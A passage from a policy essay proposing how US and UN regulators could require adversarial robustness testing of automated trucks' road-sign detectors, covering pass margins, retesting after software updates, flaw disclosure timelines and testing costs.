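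Alternatively, the rule could fix the procedure and let the patterns vary. It would specify the attack software, the level of access, the computing time, and how many of the resulting patterns the tester prints and tries on a track. Each truck would then face patterns designed for its own detector, so memorising old ones would not help. But this procedure leaves out the attacker's judgement, so a defence could pass just by blocking the specified software, as with AutoAttack.

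Track results also vary by chance. Suppose the rule allows two missed stops in 20 approaches, and a truck misses 10% of stops on average. If the approaches are independent, the truck passes 68% of the time, so two laboratories testing it would disagree 44% of the time. The *Paccar* decision suggests that the agency should write a margin into the rule and not just promise to be reasonable. For example, the rule could set the limit at 10% and treat 20 or more misses in 100 approaches as a violation, though this would require five times as many track runs. A truck at the limit would then fail about 0.2% of the time, while one that misses 30% of stops would fail about 99% of the time.

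The third option is to require manufacturers to hire outside testers and present the results in a safety case. The testers could use current attacks without any change to the rule. In a 2020 notice, NHTSA acknowledged that a one-time test of a finished vehicle can't readily verify robustness over the vehicle's life or in rare situations, and that requirements on the development process can help. But results from different testers would be hard to compare, and a manufacturer could not be sure in advance that the agency would accept its safety case.

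Such a duty might also fall outside NHTSA's power to set standards. The law defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for "performance" (govinfo), and a duty to hire a tester would regulate the company rather than how its vehicles perform. Congress could settle the matter by creating the duty itself. NHTSA withdrew a voluntary version, the AV STEP programme, in June 2026, noting that few companies seemed likely to take part and that safety groups thought a voluntary programme too weak, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

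NHTSA could require independent adversarial testing for some vehicles without a new law. A manufacturer needs an exemption to sell vehicles that don't meet every federal standard, such as some designs without manual controls, and NHTSA can attach any terms it considers appropriate. Since June 2025 it has planned to give exempted automated vehicles an initial operating authorisation that it can change as the technology develops. It could therefore require an outside adversarial test before a slow local service expands to faster roads. But a driverless truck that keeps its steering wheel and pedals may not need an exemption, and NHTSA is rewriting several standards so that fewer vehicles will need one.

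The best choice is probably to combine a fixed procedure, which gives a clear pass or fail, with a second stage in which an outside specialist attacks the system freely. The manufacturer would have to explain and deal with whatever the specialist found, but the findings would not automatically mean a fail.

### A draft rule

The table sketches such a rule for vehicles that read road signs. The numbers are illustrative, and the agency would choose the tester.

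| Element | Draft content |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Automated driving systems on public roads with no driver ready to take over, and driver aids that brake or steer in response to signs |
| Threat model | An attacker who knows the system but can't touch the vehicle, and who uses posters, or stickers on up to a fifth of a sign, to cause a missed stop or needless braking |
| Access | The model's parameters, its confidence scores and the code of any defence, on the developer's premises; if the developer causes a delay, the test period grows by the same amount |
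| Measure | The share of approaches on which the whole vehicle misses a stop or brakes needlessly, with and without an attack |
| Pass condition | In the fixed procedure, a failure rate of at most 10% under attack, with the margin above, and no worse performance on ordinary signs than the previous version |
| Duty to explain | For each attack that the specialist gets to work, a repair, a restriction on where the vehicle drives, or reasons why the risk is acceptable |
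| Report | Software version, tester, computing time, every pattern tried, number of attempts, near misses, and anything the tester could not do |
| Published | Success rates, threat model, tester and limits of the test |
| Withheld | Model parameters and source code; working patterns until the repair is in place |

The 10% limit needs the most justification. It applies to approaches to signs altered with the most effective pattern the search could find, whereas missing 10 stops in 100 would be appalling in ordinary traffic. The agency could start with a limit that the best current systems can meet and tighten it on announced dates.

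Requiring the manufacturer to explain will achieve little if the agency has to accept any explanation. The rule should let the agency limit the truck's speed or the roads it can use until the manufacturer offers a better explanation.

The agency should also expect to amend the threat model. In the Chrysler case, carmakers complained that NHTSA kept changing the airbag standard, which had been the subject of 24 notices by then. The Sixth Circuit rejected this objection and held that the law allows a standard to develop through amendments. Amendments take time, so the free attack by a specialist has to cover new methods in the meantime.

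Published results need a warning about what the test left out. The Sixth Circuit made NHTSA reconsider its tyre labels partly because the traction grade covered only straight-line braking, with no warning of this on the label. A report that a truck passed a test using stickers and posters could similarly mislead buyers if it omitted that nobody had tried to fool the truck's lidar.

### When an update needs a new test

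A test result applies to one version of the software, but a developer may release a new version every month. Countries that use type approval already have a rule for this, UN Regulation No. 156. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether the approval documents need changing and whether existing test results "no longer cover the vehicle", according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend it. The software vendor itemis notes that the rule applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

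The manufacturer tracks versions with an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. According to UNECE's *UN R156*, a newer version of the regulation requires such a number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when updating registered vehicles, unless it plans no updates for that system. An inspector could use the number to check whether the detector on the road is the one the tester attacked.

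R156 can trigger a new adversarial test only if the original approval included one. At present, a manufacturer could retrain its sign detector, make it much easier to fool, and correctly conclude that every existing test result still applies to the vehicle. If the approval included an adversarial test, the manufacturer would also have to check whether that result still applied after the retraining.

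The rule should still list the changes that count, because ordinary accuracy can stay the same while robustness falls. The list should include any change to the detector's parameters, a new camera, different image processing, a change in how the vehicle combines its camera with its map, and a move to new kinds of road. A new entertainment screen or billing system should not count if it is separate from the driving software.

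Repeating the full test for every update would be wasteful. At the invented price of $1.5 million used earlier, 12 tests a year would cost $18 million, while the test in that example was worth $4 million a year even at a 5% probability of attack. Partial retesting could work as follows for a fleet that gets a new detector every month:

1. Before each release, the developer runs the fixed computer search on the new detector, tries all earlier successful patterns again, and sends the log to the tester.
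2. If attacks succeed more often than the rule allows, the tester repeats the search and takes the best patterns to the track before the release.
3. The agency also picks some releases at random for an outside test.
4. Once a year, and after any redesign of the detector, the tester repeats everything, including the free attack.

The developer should compare each version with the last one the outside tester fully examined, rather than with the previous month's. Suppose a rise of two percentage points in the attack success rate triggers a retest. If the rate rises by 1.5 points every month, a month-to-month comparison would never trigger one, even though the rate would be 18 points higher after a year.

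Random outside tests limit how long a weakness is likely to survive if the developer misses it. If releases are monthly, each has a one in four chance of being tested, and the tester finds the weakness 80% of the time, the chance of finding it is 20% each month. Over six months, that rises to about 74%, assuming the tests are independent. The agency might want to test large fleets more often.

Urgent repairs are an exception. If a release fixes a dangerous fault, the developer should be able to send it out at once and have it tested within, say, 30 days.

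*Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), from GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, would let manufacturers seek separate approvals for the software in new and already registered vehicles, while avoiding duplicate tests where possible. Skipping a repeat test is sensible for brakes that have not changed. But a sign detector that runs the same software with a different camera may respond differently to a sticker on a sign, so the manufacturer should have to show that the earlier test result still applies.

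### Flaws in vehicles already on the road

Sooner or later, someone will find a pattern that fools trucks already in service. US manufacturers must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. But a manufacturer could argue that its truck has no defect and that the danger comes from a vandal. The rule should prevent this argument by defining a reportable flaw as any attack within the threat model that makes the whole vehicle fail and that a second tester can reproduce.

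Crash reporting doesn't fill this gap, though it has a good record for crashes. Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Its contact with companies about such reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. But a researcher who fools a truck on a closed track has no crash to report, and the monitoring duties in the UN's new R185 could also miss an attack that leaves no trace.

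Under a workable timetable, the tester would tell the manufacturer and the agency on the same day. The agency would then warn authorities in other countries and any manufacturer that uses the same detector. Fleet operators need to know as soon as they can act on the warning, for example by avoiding a route. The public should learn that the flaw exists once a repair is ready, or after 90 days at the latest, a common deadline in software security. The pattern could stay secret for longer, since anyone with a printer could use it. If an attack is already happening, the agency should warn the public immediately.

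During a recall, a company can reduce the danger before it has a full repair. Waymo recalled thousands of its driverless taxis and suspended its motorway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, TTNews reports. Similarly, a trucking company could keep its trucks off roads with stop signs for a week while its engineers retrain the stop-sign detector.

A software update can reach a whole fleet within days, but it may not fix the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars and sent them an update meant to keep drivers more attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later, after updated cars had crashed, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The easiest repair for an adversarial flaw is to train the detector on the one pattern that fooled it, so the outside tester should attack the repaired system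 again before the agency closes the recall.

### What testing costs

Very few public figures exist on the cost of adversarial tests for vehicles. NHTSA estimates that a company needs about 600 hours to prepare a voluntary safety self-assessment of its automated driving system, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks OMB Nod to Keep Tracking Self-Driving Safety Data* (2025), but that time is for writing a document and includes no attacks. The Dutch authority's €365,000 invoice to Tesla is a closer comparison, though it was for a general review.

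The lack of cost figures is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because an agency that has not studied the costs will struggle to show that its rule is practicable. The agency could pay two laboratories to test the same three or four vehicles independently. This would give it real prices and show how often the laboratories disagree, which it must know to set a fair margin.
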